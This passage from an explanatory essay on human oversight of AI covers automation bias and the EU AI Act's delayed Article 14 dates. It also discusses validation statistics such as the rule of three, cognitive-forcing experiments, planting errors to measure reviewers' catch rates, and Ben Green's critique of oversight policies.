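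The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching a face from a street camera. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because, as with consulting reports, a second signature alone may add nothing.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses too much on providers and does too little about design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, a provider could write an excellent warning, but the deployer could still give staff only twenty seconds per case. The paper also argues that a duty to make people aware of the bias would be hard to enforce. Awareness was a weak safeguard for the medical students in the prescribing experiment and the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

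Article 14 does not apply yet. The original date for many high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on 24 July, nine days earlier, postponed it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, these are the new dates:

| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
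| AI in products already subject to EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

According to the National Law Review, the listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Products in the second row include medical devices and machinery.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies therefore still have little official detail on what "effectively" overseeing a system involves.

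The German bank's loan tool and the recruiters' personality scores would probably count as high-risk if they were still in use in December 2027. Article 14 probably would not cover a consultant who asks a general chatbot to complete footnotes, because the Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose.

### What validation involves

The US guidance divides validation into three parts. Reviewers examine whether a model's design suits its purpose, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it in use. How much these checks reveal depends on practical choices, as it would for a landlord who wanted a model to pick out tenants' emails reporting water leaks so that a plumber could visit those homes first.

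The test emails should come from the landlord's own tenants. The landlord could take 2,000 from last winter, misspellings included, and have staff check repair records to see which ones reported a real leak. The staff shouldn't see the model's answers first, because they may copy its mistakes into the answers used to test it. The test should also exclude emails that the developer used for training, because the model may do better on them than on new ones.

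The landlord then needs an error measure that reflects the decision. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 emails report leaks, that each missed leak causes £500 of damage, and that each needless visit costs £50. A model that misses 10 leaks and sends plumbers to 60 dry homes compares with doing nothing as follows:

| | Leaks missed | Needless visits | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 | 60 | 96.5% | £8,000 |
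| Never flagging an email | 40 | 0 | 98.0% | £20,000 |

By accuracy, the landlord would do better to ignore every leak. By cost, the model saves £12,000.

An average can also hide a group the model serves badly. If 8 of the 40 leak reports are in languages other than English and the model misses 6 of those 8, its miss rate is 75% for those tenants and 12.5% for everyone else. Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to justify collecting more before the landlord relies on the model.

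Monitoring matters because the emails will change. The landlord might introduce a phone app that limits messages to 200 characters, and the model might miss more leaks in the shorter text. Missed leaks are hard to find by sampling. In this example, only about one unflagged email in 190 reports a leak, so checking 100 of these emails a month would find one roughly every two months, and it could take a year or more to see that misses had doubled. Comparing all later plumbing repairs with the model's earlier answers would be quicker, since a leak the model missed will usually need a plumber eventually.

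### What 300 correct answers prove

Lijo's audit formula, given earlier, is the exact version of a shortcut called the "rule of three": after *n* cases without an error, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The reasoning behind it is short. If a system errs at rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

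*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 cases, that is 1%. The next table shows how often systems with different error rates would pass such a test:

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 300 cases |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

Finding no errors in the 300 is therefore good evidence against an error rate of 2%, but weak evidence against 0.5%. Finding one error raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

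The calculation is valid only if the cases are independent. If an auditor checks 300 figures that a model took from ten spreadsheets, one misread column could make thirty figures wrong, so the audit may provide little more evidence than ten independent cases would. The cases must also represent the work the system will do. If only 20 of the 300 emails came from one group of tenants, the error rate for that group could still be almost 14%.

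The auditor must also be able to recognize errors. If an auditor caught only 44% of errors, like the experts in the *EduPanel* study, an audit that found no errors in 300 cases would only put the true error rate below about 2.3%. Finally, the 300 cases lose their value if a developer corrects the mistakes they reveal and then tests the system on them again, because the system will do well on cases for which it has already been corrected.

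### Whether to demand validation or explanation

Rules can require evidence that a system works, an account of how it works, or both. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) argues that regulators have focused too much on explanation and should make validation a central requirement. According to the paper, explanations of complex models are often unreliable and can make people trust wrong advice. Validation tests a model's results, so it is possible even when nobody can follow the model's internal process.

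One proposal is to sort AI systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. A deep neural network that performs reliably but that nobody can interpret is "valid-opaque" and would be allowed with safeguards. An explainable but insufficiently tested model would be tried out in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial with lighter rules. Systems that are both unreliable and opaque would face audits and stress tests before use and, in some cases, a ban. The proposal also calls for independent bodies to evaluate high-risk systems, and for public funding for test data so that smaller firms can afford validation.

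Whether a product is valid depends partly on where people use it, which the categories don't reflect. The landlord's model might be valid for emails in English but not for those in other languages. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel also leave open how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing, which is a large gap when a company may update a language model without changing its name. They cite the Federal Reserve's guidance as an example of mandatory validation, but the 2026 guidance that replaced it expressly sets no enforceable standards. They do place an important limit on their proposal by saying that validation must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque when they could be explained at a reasonable cost.

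Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, propose asking whether people can justify using a model, given who benefits and who suffers harm, instead of asking why it produced its output. They base this on a distinction between a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, and a normative reason, which makes the action right. They argue that programs that explain a model's output afterwards are meant to provide motivating reasons but provide normative ones at best. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

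Their best example is paracetamol. Doctors still don't fully understand how it relieves pain, but people reasonably trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines. The comparison is fair for a fixed model with a clear task. It works less well for a commercial chatbot, which may change after a company validates it, while every paracetamol tablet contains the same drug that the trials tested.

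Babic and colleagues also imagine a simple, fully transparent program that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it reduces a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the program would trust it less, so understanding isn't sufficient for trust. But transparency still helps, because someone reading the rules would notice the sports car immediately, while someone testing an opaque version would find it only if they thought to compare patients by car.

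They also draw a comparison with appeals judges, who consider whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and don't try to discover his true motives. But courts do sometimes consider whether a stated reason is the real one. In the census case described earlier, the US Supreme Court rejected a reason because it was contrived, although enforcing voting rights is a good reason to collect data.

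Justifying a system as a whole also doesn't show whether it treated a particular person correctly. A bank with an accurate loan model and a fair policy can still refuse a customer because of a mistyped income, as in the earlier example. The customer needs to know which facts the bank used, so the bank must keep a record of the inputs and provide a way to appeal, but it doesn't necessarily have to explain everything inside the model.

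A 2026 reply in the journal *Minds and Machines* objects that judging a tool by accuracy alone misses failures of oversight. Suppose two hospitals each use the same tool on 10,000 patients, and it gets 300 of them wrong. In one hospital, staff have the time and authority to stop 200 of those errors, so 100 reach patients. In the other, nobody can overrule the tool, so all 300 do. A validation report on the tool would be identical for both hospitals. Detecting the difference requires testing the staff and the tool together.

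### Recording a judgement first, or waiting

Several experiments have tested routines that might make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In the best known, published in 2021 as *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants simply saw the advice, with or without supporting information. Others had to make their own choice first, wait before the advice appeared, or click to request it.

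These "cognitive forcing" obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong advice than explanations alone did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chooses software by asking its staff what they like might therefore remove the most effective safeguard. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the obstacles than other people did.

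Later studies support asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice, but they also show a drawback. In a 2024 paper, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had people judge defendants in invented criminal cases. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before judging than when they saw it afterwards.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested the same routine on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Writing an answer down may make people more attached to it, which helps if the answer is correct but does harm if it isn't. The routine did not slow the readings.

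The benefit can also be small, as it was for the mammogram readers in Milan.

First judgements provide the record of changed minds described earlier, even where they offer little protection, though collecting one for every case may take too much time. If an unaided judgement takes four minutes, collecting them for a random 100 of 1,000 cases adds less than seven hours of work. But if the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, only about five of those 100 will show how staff respond to a wrong answer.

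### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An organization can get more evidence about wrong answers by planting some itself. Similarly, airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Before a draft report goes to review, a firm could add invented references or change some of the figures, keeping a list of every alteration.

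The results can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors and also find 12 real ones. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the 12 are about 40% of the total, so the drafts contained about 30 real errors and about 18 got through. A small test gives a much less precise estimate. A reviewer who catches 8 of 20 planted errors also scores 40%, but the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

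The estimate is reliable only to the extent that planted errors resemble real ones. If a firm plants only broken web links, its reviewers may score well and still miss references to invented books. Practice on planted errors has the same limitation, as Becker and colleagues found with their added search targets.

Reviewing 100 planted errors at five minutes each takes more than eight hours. The firm must also remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before a client or patient sees them. It should tell staff that the tests exist, but not where the errors are, or they may feel that their employer is trying to trap them. Unlike recording first judgements, though, planting errors tests the whole review under ordinary conditions, including the deadline and the reviewer's other work.

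### When oversight makes a flawed system acceptable

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when organizations obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the damage the algorithms cause.

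For example, a city might hesitate to buy software that predicts which parents will neglect their children, because the predictions are often wrong. The vendor replies that a social worker will make every final decision. The city buys the software, and the social worker approves most of its suggestions. When a mistake harms a family, the city blames her. Without the promise of oversight, the city might have rejected the software or demanded better software.

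Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before using it. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. Article 14 could support a similar requirement if courts or standards bodies read "effectively" strictly, but a company could also try to satisfy the article with a stop button and a training course.

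Other scholars accept much of the evidence about human error but still support oversight. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, much as democracies divide power because they don't fully trust officials. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be involved for reasons other than catching errors, such as taking responsibility or treating someone with dignity. A tenant facing eviction may reasonably want a person to hear her out, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

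This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't answer Green's objection if the agency also claims that the person makes the system safe. An official needs time with the tenant if the job is to listen, and independent evidence, the power to overrule the software and a measured catch rate if the job is to catch errors. An employee who has to approve forty files in a morning can't do either job.

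Green's requirement would also burden small councils, which can't easily run an experiment before each purchase, and slow approval could delay tools that make fewer mistakes than their staff do now. Councils that buy the same software could share the cost of testing it, but each would still have to find out how well its own reviewers catch the software's errors. A council could test this in a limited trial, with planted errors and staff working at their normal pace, before the software affects anyone's benefits or home.
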